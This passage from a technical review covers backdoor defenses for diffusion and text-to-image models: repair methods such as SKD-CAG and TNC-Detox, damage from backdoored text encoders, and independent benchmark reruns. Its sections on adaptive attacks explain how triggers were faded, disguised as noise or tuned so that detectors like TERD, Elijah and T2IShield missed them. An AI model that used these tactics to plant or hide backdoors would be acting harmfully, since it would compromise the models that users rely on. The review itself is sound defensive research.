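For the repair, Wang and colleagues measured only ASR and this similarity, not FID or the CLIP score on clean prompts. In Arad and colleagues' own tests on factual edits, ReFACT hardly changed either, moving FID from 12.67 to 12.48 and the CLIP score from 26.50 to 26.44. But its edits spread to related words, so turning "apple" into an avocado also changed "Granny Smith". Lin and colleagues later tested T2IShield's repair independently in their BackdoorDM benchmark.

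### When the trigger contains an ordinary word

An empty prompt is a reasonable replacement for a stray Cyrillic letter but a poor one for "beautiful cat", because it removes the cat along with the zebra. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TNC-Detect, tested UCE and ReFACT on an EvilEdit model that draws a zebra for "beautiful dog". The paper calculated FID against images from a clean model instead of real photographs.

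UCE reduced ASR from 47 to 0.6 percent, but FID on clean prompts rose from 36 to 112. ReFACT barely affected clean prompts but reduced ASR only to 37 percent. With ReFACT, ASR also remained at 75 percent for BadT2I's sentence trigger and 82 percent for a personalization attack. ReFACT succeeded only against BadT2I's invisible-character trigger, reducing ASR from 100 to 0.5 percent with no loss of quality. It may therefore work better against single-token triggers than against phrases.

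A defender could give "beautiful cat" the meaning of "cat" instead. EvilEdit preserves the normal effect of "cat" alone, so the correct meaning is still in the model. The defender would have to know which word names the object and which one only completes the trigger. Neither T2IShield nor *Backdoor Sentinel* tests this, but the next method uses a similar idea.

### Training the model to imitate itself

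*Sealing The Backdoor* introduces SKD-CAG, short for self-knowledge distillation with cross-attention guidance. Distillation usually trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In SKD-CAG, the backdoored model is both teacher and student. The teacher gets a clean prompt, the student gets the same prompt with the trigger added, and training pulls the student's response toward the teacher's. Elijah's removal term works in much the same way for noise triggers.

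The loss has two parts:

L = (1 − α)·L_pred + α·L_attn

L_pred is the mean squared difference between the two noise predictions, L_attn is the same measure for the two sets of attention maps, and α is 0.5. The teacher's prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the teacher has no maps for the trigger's maps to match. The researchers tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention; a black image, which suppresses it; and the map of a random word put in the trigger's place.

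The same five researchers had already proposed spatial attention unlearning (SAU) a few months earlier. Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, average the latents from clean prompts and from triggered ones, and subtract one average from the other to see where the trigger acts. In a new image, SAU looks for regions that resemble this difference and blends in the clean latent there:

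h_final = h_p·(1 − m_1)·(1 − m_2) + α·h_c·m_1 + ½·α·h_c·m_2

Here h_p is the latent with the trigger, h_c is the clean latent, and α sets the strength of the correction. The mask m_1 covers the most affected region, and m_2 covers a wider area around it. If the trigger adds a patch in the top left corner, m_1 should be close to 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere.

SAU, as described, corrects one image at a time and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model doesn't unlearn anything, despite the method's name. It also needs h_c, apparently the latent for the same prompt without the trigger. A defender who has that latent could delete the trigger from the prompt and use the clean image.

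Both papers tested BadT2I backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using about 100 prompts. The removal rate is the share of triggered prompts that produced a clean image, so the remaining attack success rate (ASR) is 100 percent minus the removal rate. The quality score is CLIP-IQA, which estimates how good an image looks but not whether it fits the prompt.

| Method | Patch, removal | Patch, quality | Style, removal | Style, quality |
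|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.650 | – | 0.702 |
| Fine-tuning on the original clean images | 97% | 0.674 | 81% | 0.637 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 0.584 | 59% | 0.714 |
| SAU | 100% | 0.702 | partial | – |
| Distillation without attention maps | 97% | 0.693 | 90% | 0.705 |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 100% | 0.689 | 85% | 0.714 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.707 | 93% | 0.716 |
| SKD-CAG, random word | 45% | 0.668 | 76% | 0.712 |

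Neither paper reports FID, the CLIP score or the ASR before repair. The "CLIP score" in the SAU paper's abstract is a CLIP-IQA figure. SAU has trouble with styles because a black-and-white picture, for example, has no particular region to replace.

The attention maps contribute less to removal than the method's name suggests. Distillation without them removed 97 percent of the patches and 90 percent of the styles, and the best version with them removed 3 percentage points more of each. Training on the maps alone removed nothing. This may be because a map records where a word affects the picture but not what it adds there. The maps' main benefit seems to be that the repaired picture stays closer to the original, although the researchers show this only with examples.

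SKD-CAG also worked with only part of the trigger. The full trigger was "New Trigger", and a repair that used only "New" still removed 99 percent of the patches. This helps the defender, but it also trains the model to ignore the word "new", and the tests don't show how the repaired model handles ordinary prompts that contain it, such as a request for a new car.

That would be a serious problem for "beautiful cat". The method assumes that a trigger is irrelevant to the rest of the prompt, so deleting it leaves the picture the user wanted. If the defender deletes the whole phrase, the teacher generates a scene with no cat. Deleting only "cat" also removes the cat and could teach the model to ignore cats. The student gets the right example only if the defender deletes "beautiful" and keeps "cat".

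### Learning from a clean model's pictures

*Backdoor Sentinel* repairs a model without locating the trigger. Its repair method, TNC-Detox, needs one prompt flagged by the detector, the timesteps at which abnormal behavior was detected, and a second model that responds normally to that prompt.

Suppose the flagged prompt is "a beautiful cat walking among people". A language model writes 100 longer versions by adding details before or after the original words, which it must not change, so any trigger survives. The clean model draws a cat for each version and the backdoored model draws a zebra. TNC-Detox then trains the backdoored model with the loss

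‖ε_θ(x_ref, t, c) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(ε_θ(x_ref, t, c), ε_θ(x_bad, t, c))

Here c is the triggered prompt, and x_ref and x_bad are the clean and backdoored pictures with noise added. The first term is ordinary diffusion training, which teaches the model to draw the cat. The second makes the model's predictions for the two pictures less alike, to disrupt the process that produces the zebra. Wang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this can harm image quality, so for each attack they train only in the part of the denoising process where TNC-Detect found the disturbance.

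The repair takes 50 updates, or about three minutes on an A100 graphics processor. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean FID before | Clean FID after | Triggered FID before | Triggered FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 | 54.4 | 46.3 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 | 56.3 | 49.6 |
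| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 | 134.5 | 60.1 |
| Personalization | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 | 179.1 | 36.0 |
| Average | 84.9% | 1.5% | 42.9 | 42.4 | 106.1 | 48.0 |

The paper reports that the repair invalidates 98.5 percent of triggered samples, but this figure is the average share on which the backdoor fails after the repair. The backdoor already failed on about 15 percent before the repair, mostly because EvilEdit worked less than half the time. The repair still greatly reduces the backdoors' success rate, and the fall in EvilEdit's triggered FID suggests that triggered prompts produce dogs again.

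Clean FID, where lower is better, rose by 11 percent for the invisible character, 13 percent for the sentence and 22 percent for EvilEdit. The average obscures this loss of quality because FID improved greatly on the personalization model. FID also favors this repair because it measures distance from a clean model's images, and the repair trains on such images. If a company has fine-tuned a model to look different from standard Stable Diffusion, moving it closer to the standard may make it worse. The clean prompts for EvilEdit contained no dogs, so they couldn't reveal damage to the ordinary word "dog".

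In a separate test of artistic styles, the share of images that showed the requested style fell only slightly after the repair, from 94 to 91 percent for Van Gogh and from 82 to 80 percent for Picasso.

Both terms of the loss and the choice of timesteps matter. Without the second term, average ASR fell only to 39 percent, and training at all timesteps with the same number of updates left it at 30 percent. For the sentence trigger, training at all timesteps took 200 updates to reduce ASR to 0.3 percent and raised clean FID to 50.6.

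This repair requires a clean model. Wang, Gu and colleagues argue that a company that has one would still want to repair its own model rather than switch, to keep what its own model has learned. They add that the clean model has to behave normally only on the flagged prompt. It can also be a different kind of model. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to repair the larger Stable Diffusion XL, which reduced ASR to between 0 and 5.5 percent and raised clean FID by up to 6.4 points.

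### Damage that appears without the trigger

All these repairs assume that a backdoored model works properly until someone uses the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that this isn't always true when the attacker has changed the text encoder. They used RickRolling to plant a trigger that makes pictures black-and-white. Without the trigger, the model sometimes failed to produce that style when asked, returning a color picture for "a black and white photo of a cat".

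To measure the damage, Chen and Zhu compared each prompt's vector in the clean and backdoored encoders:

drift = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

A prompt has zero drift if its vector is the same in both. They tested 120 prompts related to the target, such as "a grayscale photo of a car", and 120 neutral ones, all without the trigger. The related prompts' average drift was 9.4 times the neutral prompts' average for the black-and-white backdoor, 3.2 times for a backdoor that blurs pictures, and 1.5 times for one that adds a dog.

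They explain this by the conflicting aims of the attacker's training, which pulls triggered prompts toward the target while trying to keep clean prompts where they were. If x_0 is the target prompt and δ a small change in its wording, the displacement of a nearby prompt is roughly

Δf(x_0 + δ) ≈ Δf(x_0) + J·δ

where J measures how quickly the displacement changes around the target. Training keeps the first term small, but nothing holds J down, so the neighbors move more than the target does. In the measurements, small changes of wording did shift the vectors more near the target than elsewhere, and mostly in a few shared directions.

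The drift also affected the images. CLIP similarity between prompt and image fell by as much as 0.10, about a third of its normal value, on the black-and-white prompts and hardly changed on neutral ones. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Standard tests miss this because they average over all kinds of prompts. If similarity falls by 0.10 on 1 percent of prompts and stays the same on the rest, the average falls by only 0.001.

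Chen and Zhu also fine-tuned a clean encoder on ordinary captions and saw no such decline, but they tested it on general prompts, so the comparison doesn't rule out that harmless fine-tuning also worsens results on black-and-white prompts. The effect also depends on the attack. For the dog backdoor, the two groups' CLIP similarities did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). A personalization attack that trains only the new token's vector caused almost no damage.

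Chen and Zhu argue that cutting the trigger's link leaves the drift in place, though they didn't test any repaired models. The design of the repairs supports their argument. UCE and ReFACT are meant to preserve the backdoored model's behavior on everything except the trigger, so they also preserve its mistakes. SKD-CAG would copy the same mistakes from its teacher. TNC-Detox learns from a clean model, but only on variations of a flagged prompt, and Wang, Gu and colleagues did not test it on RickRolling.

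Chen and Zhu suggest retraining the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts, but replacing it is often simpler. RickRolling changes only the text encoder, so a defender whose model should contain the standard CLIP encoder can restore the original file, which removes both the trigger and the drift. A company that has fine-tuned the encoder would lose that work. Replacing the encoder also does not fix the EvilEdit model, which would still generate zebras.

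## Whether attackers who know a defense can evade it

The code for Elijah and TERD is public, so an attacker can study both defenses and test a model against them before publishing it. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. A newer attack can evade a defense without being adaptive. MasqLoRA, for example, would escape a scan of the base model because its backdoor is in an adapter.

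Tests on newer attacks show whether a detector can handle unfamiliar attacks, but not how it performs when an attacker tries to evade it. The PureDiffusion tests on hard-to-recover triggers fall between these two cases, because the researchers chose the triggers for their difficulty but did not tailor them to a particular defense.

Attackers who publish a backdoored model can adapt it only to the defenses they know about at the time, but a defender can scan the same file years later with a better method.

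### Attempts to hide the shift from Elijah

An and colleagues tested two attacks designed with exact knowledge of how Elijah works. In the first, the attacker added Elijah's removal loss to the backdoor training to suppress the distribution shift at timestep T. In the second, the attacker kept timestep T clean and confined the shift to the later denoising steps, which Elijah does not examine. Neither attack produced a working backdoor.

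An and colleagues explain that the first failure occurs because the two training goals contradict each other. In the earlier one-pixel example for BadDiffusion, the backdoor requires the network to output 0.8, while the removal loss pulls the output toward 0.3, so a compromise of 0.55 satisfies neither goal.

The contradiction is less obvious for TrojDiff, which trains the network to predict only the noise. Both goals then require an output of about 0.3. An and colleagues don't say which attack they modified, so their result may not apply to all three.

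The second failure is more surprising, because the first denoising step removes only about 1 percent of the trigger, so leaving that step clean should hardly change what the later steps receive. An and colleagues say that the first step could not support the shift learned by the next one, but they give no success rates and don't say how many settings they tried. The attack may be impossible or may have needed more work. PureDiffusion is less exposed to this strategy because it searches for the trigger over the first 50 steps.

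### Weakening the trigger to get past TERD

TERD relies on a difference between triggered and clean noise, so an attacker might try to evade it by making the trigger fainter. Mo and colleagues tested this by multiplying each trigger by a factor η between 0 and 1 and planting the backdoor again.

Scaling down the 14×14 patch from the earlier example makes TERD's check of single noise samples less reliable. At full strength, the patch has a norm of 14, and the average scores of clean and triggered noise are each seven standard deviations from the decision boundary. Multiplying the patch by η multiplies this distance by η. At η = 0.1, the scores average −0.98 for clean noise and +0.98 for triggered noise, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Each average is 0.7 standard deviations from the boundary, so TERD misjudges about a quarter of the samples.

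The scores TERD uses to classify whole models fall faster. The mean divergence, M, shrinks with the square of η, and the variance, V, shrinks with the fourth power of η.

| η | Distance from boundary, in standard deviations | Samples misjudged | M | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | About 1 in a trillion | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.02% | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.8% | 0.0086 | 0.0003 |
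| 0.1 | 0.7 | 24% | 0.00096 | 0.000004 |

These figures assume that the defender has recovered the trigger perfectly. In practice, the error in the recovered trigger has to be smaller than the real trigger's norm, which is only 1.4 at η = 0.1. TERD's average error on full-strength TrojDiff triggers was 4.3.

In the experiments, TERD's detection declined only when η was extremely low, such as 0.1 for TrojDiff, and at that point the attack also badly damaged the model's normal images. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between clean and triggered noise. If a quarter of clean samples look more like triggered ones, the network, like TERD, can't reliably separate the two, so it can't reliably match each sample to the right image. They argue that a person would notice the damage even without TERD.

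This is a good argument against fading a trigger that the defender can recover. It is weaker when the defender can't, because the network may still recognize a pattern that TERD has missed. Even in the patch example, TERD might fail before the backdoor does as the trigger fades. At η = 0.3, the patch adds about as much to M as the random residue on a clean model did in the earlier example, yet someone who knows the trigger would misjudge only 1.8 percent of samples. Mo and colleagues' results suggest that such a gap did not help the attacker with the triggers they tried. Their introduction mentions "sophisticated adaptive attacks", but fading the trigger is the only one they report.

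### Triggers that are hard to recover or resemble noise

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *UIBDiffusion*, reported that imperceptible triggers evaded both defenses, with Elijah missing the backdoor at all seven poisoning rates and TERD flagging none of the triggered noise. These triggers still shift the noise, as An and colleagues' theory requires, but the assumption that a search can recover the trigger from that shift did not hold. Han and colleagues had both defenses in mind but did not optimize the triggers against either one, so an informed attacker might achieve more than this result shows.

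Sui and colleagues attacked their own detector, DisDet, with triggers that resemble ordinary noise. DisDet passed 99.8 to 99.9 percent of the samples with these triggers and 99.8 percent of clean samples, so it could no longer tell the two apart. It relies on triggers changing the overall mix of values in the noise, which these did not. The backdoor still worked at least 80 percent of the time, and FID on normal images hardly changed. The trade-off that Mo and colleagues found between evasion and image quality therefore doesn't always hold.

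The PureDiffusion researchers try to counter evasion by combining tests with different weaknesses, checking both the recovered trigger and the images it produces. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* reports that the combination caught 97 to 98 percent of backdoored models, whether the attacker used several targets or a faint trigger.

The researchers tried these two strategies separately, but an informed attacker could use both. The image test alone caught 52 percent of the models with several targets, and the trigger test alone caught 24 percent of those with faint triggers. If those rates still applied and the two tests failed independently, the combined detector would catch only about 64 percent of models with both features. Nobody has reported testing it on such models. In Truong and Le's later tests, PureDiffusion caught none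 of the models with newer, nearly invisible triggers, which also shows that two tests can fail together.

### Adaptive tests of prompt detectors

The DAA detector flags a prompt when attention to its end marker changes too slowly. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests DAA against an attacker who knows this and modifies EvilEdit to disturb that marker's attention as little as possible. The AUROC figures include only prompts on which the attack succeeded.

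| Model | FID | Attack success rate | AUROC, DAA-I | AUROC, DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Stable Diffusion | 19.07 | – | – | – |
| EvilEdit | 18.82 | 80% | 0.786 | 0.860 |
| EvilEdit, adapted to DAA | 18.58 | 56% | 0.743 | 0.828 |

The adapted attack was slightly harder to detect but worked much less often, and a rough calculation suggests that the attacker would have done better to ignore the defense. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow equally wide bell curves and the defender accepts false alarms on 5 percent of clean prompts, DAA-S would catch about 45 percent of the successful prompts from ordinary EvilEdit and 38 percent of those from the adapted version. Multiplying the share missed by the success rate gives the share of all triggered prompts that would succeed undetected, which is about 44 percent for ordinary EvilEdit and 35 percent for the adapted version.

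This supports DAA, but the test was mild. The researchers made a single change to EvilEdit and did not search for the version that best evaded the detector. DAA was also already fairly weak against EvilEdit. A harder test would have adapted RickRolling, which DAA-S detected with an AUROC of 0.998, to see how far an attacker could lower that score.

T2IShield did much worse against IBA, which the same group designed partly to suppress the signs that T2IShield and UFID use to detect backdoors. *Trigger without Trace* reports that 97 percent of IBA's triggered prompts passed T2IShield's norm test, 99.5 percent passed its covariance test and 99.25 percent passed UFID. The attack still succeeded more than 97.5 percent of the time. IBA broke the assumptions that a trigger makes the other words' attention maps alike and that it makes the images alike.

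But these pass rates depend on where the defender sets the cutoff. The norm test had an AUROC of 0.941 on IBA in the DAA tests. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a cutoff that flagged 5 percent of clean prompts would catch about 70 percent of IBA's prompts. The defender could set this cutoff by scoring clean prompts alone, without having seen IBA.

The main results for UFID, NaviT2I, GrainPS, BlackMirror, SET and TNC-Detect come from tests on known backdoors that were not designed to evade those detectors. They don't show how well each detector would withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

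In the main comparison in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, NDDL did well even on STEBA, the hardest attack for it, but STEBA wasn't designed to evade NDDL. An attacker who knows the defense could also learn what normal generation looks like, using only the model and some clean prompts. The comparison doesn't show whether a backdoor can remain useful while its disturbance stays below twice the normal prediction error, the limit above which NDDL's theory guarantees detection.

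### What a convincing test would require

The attacker in such a test should know the detector's score and cutoff, and should try hard to beat them. The researchers should first show that the attacker can plant a working backdoor without trying to hide it. They can then put increasing weight on evasion and measure attack success, normal image quality and detection at every setting. Mo and colleagues' experiment with η follows this design, but varies only the trigger's strength. The DAA paper measures all three quantities, but at only one setting.

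Detection rates are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, with a cutoff chosen using clean models or prompts before the attack begins. Otherwise, an attack can appear to defeat a detector when it has only got past a poorly chosen cutoff, as IBA partly did with T2IShield.

If a defense combines several tests, the attacker should try to defeat all of them at once. If it also repairs the model, the researchers should search the repaired model for other working triggers, as An and colleagues did after their shortest repair.

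Papers need to report failed attacks in as much detail as successful ones, including the number of attempts. If ten independent attempts fail, the true success rate could be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A hundred failures would lower that limit to about 3 percent. Even a low rate matters when attackers have the detector's code, because they can keep trying in private and publish only a model that passes. With a 3 percent chance per attempt, they would need about 33 attempts on average.

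## Whether published results hold up in independent tests

Most of the figures for these defenses come from the researchers who designed them. Other groups have rerun some of them, sometimes getting the same results but often much worse ones. Most of those groups were also presenting a rival defense. The main exception is BackdoorDM, by Lin and colleagues, who designed none of the four defenses they tested.

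### How BackdoorDM scores attacks and defenses

BackdoorDM combines attacks, defenses and scoring methods in one public code base. Lin and colleagues released it in February 2025, revised it in July and published it at NeurIPS 2025. The published version covers nine attacks, including BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, RickRolling, BadT2I and EvilEdit. It tests four defenses, Elijah, TERD, T2IShield and textual perturbation, but not PureDiffusion, UFID, NaviT2I or anything newer.

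When the target is a fixed image, a program can compare pixels. For other targets, BackdoorDM uses GPT-4o to evaluate the generated image. For example, a trigger might be meant to replace the dog with a cat in a prompt about a dog asleep on a bed near a window. GPT-4o checks whether a cat appears, which gives the attack success rate (ASR), and whether the bed and window are still there, which shows how much of the prompt survived. BackdoorDM also measures how accurately the model follows clean prompts.

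A single judge applies the same standard to every attack, so its results are easier to compare than success rates from separate papers, which often use different judges. It can still misjudge whether an attack succeeded.

### The four defenses in BackdoorDM

| Defense | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TERD | Detection of triggered noise samples | 100% |
| Elijah, repair | Rise in error against the target image, BadDiffusion | 0.34 |
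| Elijah, repair | The same, TrojDiff | 0.04 |
| Elijah, repair | The same, invisible trigger | 0.00 |
| Textual perturbation | Change in BadT2I's ASR | +43 points |
| T2IShield | ASR | Fell to 0 |
| T2IShield | Accuracy on clean prompts, RickRolling | Fell from 83.41% to 0 |

TERD held up best in independent tests. Lin and colleagues reproduced the perfect score that Mo and colleagues had reported for screening noise samples. This supports the method, but not for every trigger, since it failed to detect Han and colleagues' imperceptible triggers.

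Elijah's repair clearly worked on only one of the three attacks. The error in the table is the mean squared difference between triggered images and the attacker's target, so a successful repair should raise it. For BadDiffusion it rose by 0.34, which means that the images moved well away from the target. For TrojDiff it rose by 0.04. If TrojDiff's images matched the target exactly before the repair, their pixel values typically differed from it by only 0.2 afterwards. An and colleagues had reported that the repair stopped TrojDiff completely and cut the images' structural similarity to the target by 96 percent. Structural similarity can fall sharply even when pixel values change little, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, the mean squared difference between ordinary pictures and a fixed target would probably be more than 0.04.

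The result for the invisible trigger is less surprising, because *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* had already found Elijah ineffective against this kind of trigger. Two groups have now reported the same finding.

Textual perturbation raised BadT2I's attack success rate by 43 points, so the backdoor worked at most 57 percent of the time before the defense. Chew and colleagues' tests of the method did not include BadT2I. One possible explanation for the increase is that the perturbation garbled the ordinary words but left the trigger intact. BadT2I can use an invisible character as its trigger, which swapping synonyms or misspelling words may not remove. The garbled description might then have had less influence on the image, making the attacker's target more likely to appear.

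T2IShield's ASR of zero is the hardest result to interpret, because a model that never draws what a clean prompt describes would also have an ASR of zero, even with the backdoor still in place. Three plausible explanations are that the repair ruined the model, that T2IShield blocked the prompts, or that the benchmark recorded a zero for a case it could not score.

Blocking prompts at T2IShield's published false-alarm rate would not explain an accuracy of zero. On RickRolling, its norm test wrongly flagged about 8 percent of clean prompts, which would reduce accuracy from 83 percent to about 77. The repair may have ruined the model, since UCE, one of T2IShield's two editing methods, badly damaged clean images in the *Backdoor Sentinel* tests. But even a badly damaged model usually draws some simple objects correctly, so a score of exactly zero looks more like a software or scoring problem.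 Until someone finds the cause, the zero ASR is not good evidence that T2IShield's repair works.

### Elijah's detector in other hands

Three groups have published detection results for Elijah on the same three attacks. The table compares An and colleagues' random forest results with two reruns by researchers who developed competing defenses. Mo and colleagues' figures are for a detector trained on both clean and backdoored models.

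| Attack | An and colleagues, accuracy | Mo and colleagues, clean models passed | Mo and colleagues, backdoored models caught | PureDiffusion researchers, backdoored models caught (standard triggers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 51.7% | 89.1% |
| TrojDiff | 98.4% | 0% | 100% | 43.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 3% | 62.3% | 11.5% |

Mo and colleagues reverse the usual meanings of true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) in work on detection. In their paper, TPR is the share of clean models that a detector recognizes as clean, and TNR is the share of backdoored models that it catches. They report a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 100 for Elijah on TrojDiff, which means that Elijah called every model backdoored. Under the usual definitions, the same figures would mean that it called every model clean.

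With clean and backdoored models weighted equally, Elijah's accuracy was 76 percent on BadDiffusion, 50 percent on TrojDiff and 33 percent on VillanDiffusion. Guessing would get 50 percent. Reversing Elijah's classifications on VillanDiffusion would have made them more accurate than guessing, which suggests that its scores contained some information but its threshold was in the wrong place.

Mo and colleagues attribute Elijah's poor results to its fixed λ and its assumption that triggered images look alike. They also found that its recovered triggers sometimes produced very poor images, which could also explain the missed backdoors. On BadDiffusion, Elijah detected the backdoor in 62 of 120 models, about as many as if it recognized only three of the six trigger-target combinations.

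Elijah classified every clean model as clean in the BadDiffusion test and none in the TrojDiff test. A wrong λ does not explain this difference, because clean models have no planted trigger to recover in either test. Either the clean models or the detector must have differed between the tests. The most likely cause is the detector's training set. Mo and colleagues trained TERD's own detector on only five clean models and seem to have trained Elijah's the same way. A classifier trained on so few could easily misclassify clean models trained with different code. An and colleagues trained theirs on a larger and more varied collection.

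The version calibrated on clean models alone also did badly. In the BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion tests, it passed 68, 60 and 50 percent of the clean models and caught 22, 48 and 58 percent of the backdoored ones. Elijah's original procedure sets the threshold so that only 5 percent of clean models fail. Here 32 to 50 percent failed, which suggests that the calibration models were unlike the test models.

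Mo and colleagues also planted the VillanDiffusion backdoor in a different kind of diffusion model, EDM, which treats time as continuous and which An and colleagues had not tested. Two of the rerun's percentages, 62.33 and 21.55, do not correspond to any whole number of models out of 120, so they may be misprints or averages of several runs.

Both reruns suggest that Elijah's near-perfect accuracy depended on its original test conditions, but the failures differed. Mo and colleagues got their worst results from false alarms, while the PureDiffusion researchers found that Elijah missed most TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion backdoors. TERD also fell short of its original perfect score when the PureDiffusion researchers ran it.

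### Why the same defense gets different scores

The choice of trigger can affect results more than the choice of defense. In the PureDiffusion tests, TERD detected most VillanDiffusion models with standard triggers but very few with difficult ones. Tests that use only the triggers published with each attack would not show this difference.

Detection results also depend on the clean examples used in the test. T2IShield did little better than chance on EvilEdit in three papers but much better in a fourth, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, possibly because the clean prompts there had different subjects from the triggered ones.

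Repairs are hard to compare because researchers report damage in different units. Suppose one repair raises FID from 4 to 6 and another from 20 to 22. Both add 2 points, but the first is a 50 percent increase and the second is a 10 percent increase. An and colleagues report relative changes for Elijah, while Diff-Cleanse's figures appear to be absolute, so a reader comparing the two tables could easily rank the repairs wrongly.

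Researchers who compare a new defense with a rival usually run the rival with its published settings, as Mo and colleagues did with Elijah. Those settings suit the models in the rival's own paper, so the new defense, whose settings suit the models being tested, has an advantage even if everyone acts in good faith. It would be fairer to give both defenses the same clean models for calibration and the same amount of tuning.

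Some of NaviT2I's published results held up when developers of competing methods tested it. The SET paper reports the same AUROC on RickRolling as Zhai and colleagues, and the TNC-Detect paper reports scores within 0.04 of the originals on both BadT2I triggers. NaviT2I was weaker against EvilEdit in all three papers. The papers disagree most on personalization attacks, which come in several forms, some of which may take effect too late for NaviT2I to detect.

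### Which generators the evidence covers

Tests of defenses against noise triggers have mostly used small models that generate CIFAR-10 pictures or faces. Mo and colleagues went a little further by testing TERD on VillanDiffusion backdoors in score-based models and consistency models. Consistency models turn noise into a finished image in one or a few steps. TERD's detector, trained on ordinary diffusion models, made no mistakes on either type. The same kind of equation describes all these models, which is why VillanDiffusion can attack them and TERD's two-noise comparison can work on them.

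Most evidence on text triggers comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, which introduced the NDDL detector, covers the widest range of generators. The table shows the share of prompts that each of three detectors classified correctly for the RickRolling attack. The PixArt-α results appear to be for the same attack.

| Generator | Denoising network | UFID | NaviT2I | NDDL |
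|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | 62.0% | 88.0% | 98.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | U-Net | 55.8% | 84.1% | 97.3% |
| PixArt-α | Transformer | 52.5% | 85.5% | 92.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Transformer | 42.2% | 83.8% | 91.2% |

Most results changed little with a larger U-Net. Across five attacks and five detectors, the largest drop from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to XL was 9 points, for NaviT2I on STEBA, and no other drop exceeded 7 points.

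Detection was harder on the transformer models. NDDL's accuracy fell from 98.2 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 91.2 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is still good but means almost five times as many errors. NaviT2I lost only about 4 points. Its AUROC of 0.825 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is close to the 0.828 that Zhai and colleagues had measured on that model for RickRolling's attribute version, although they got 0.999 when the trigger replaced the whole prompt.

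UFID did worse than guessing on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with an AUROC of 0.401. Images from clean prompts must therefore have resembled one another more than images from triggered prompts did, whereas UFID relies on the opposite. This result matters to customers of hosted generators, who can't see the model's internal activity, because UFID is the only detector in the table that works without it.

Some detectors need changes before they can run on a transformer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has no separate cross-attention layers, because its text and image tokens attend to one another in the same layers, so the NDDL researchers used the weights from this joint attention instead. NDDL relies on clean generation following a regular course, which the researchers observed on all four generators. But they compared the courses of clean and triggered prompts across all five attacks only on Stable Diffusion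 1.5.

RickRolling is also a limited test of a new generator design, because it changes the text encoder but not the denoising network. Good results against it do not show whether a detector would catch a backdoor in the denoising transformer itself, similar to those BadT2I and EvilEdit plant in a U-Net. The newest generator in this comparison, Stable Diffusion 3.5, dates from 2024 and is already two years old.

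### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate means in practice

NDDL's designers tested it on 2,000 prompts, half of them clean, so its 99.0 percent accuracy on BadT2I means it made 20 mistakes. If 10 of those were false alarms, the false-alarm rate was 1 percent. NDDL would have raised about 1,000 alarms in that test, so 10 false ones would hardly matter.

Triggers would be far rarer in a real service. Suppose a service handles 10 million prompts and one in 100,000 contains a trigger, for a total of 100. A detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would also flag about 100,000 clean prompts. Even if it caught every trigger, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

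The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of prompts that contain a trigger, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. The table uses the same 10 million prompts and assumes that the detector catches every trigger.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,499,985 | 1 in 15,001 |
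| 1% | 99,999 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 1 in 2 |

The 15 percent in the top row is BlackMirror's average false-alarm rate in its designers' main tests. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a person spending one minute on each alarm would need about 1,700 hours to find the 100 triggered prompts. Blocking every flagged prompt automatically would avoid that work but also reject one legitimate request in 100.

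Half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.001 percent. The published tests are too small to show that any detector achieves this. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean prompts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, which would mean 30,000 false alarms in this example. Confirming a rate of 0.001 percent would take about 300,000 clean prompts with no false alarms.

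A service could run a slower detector on the prompts that a fast one flags. If both had a 1 percent false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, about 1,000 false alarms would remain, and one alarm in 11 would be real. But an unusual clean prompt may well set off both detectors, in which case the second would remove fewer false alarms. The second detector could also miss some of the real triggers the first caught.
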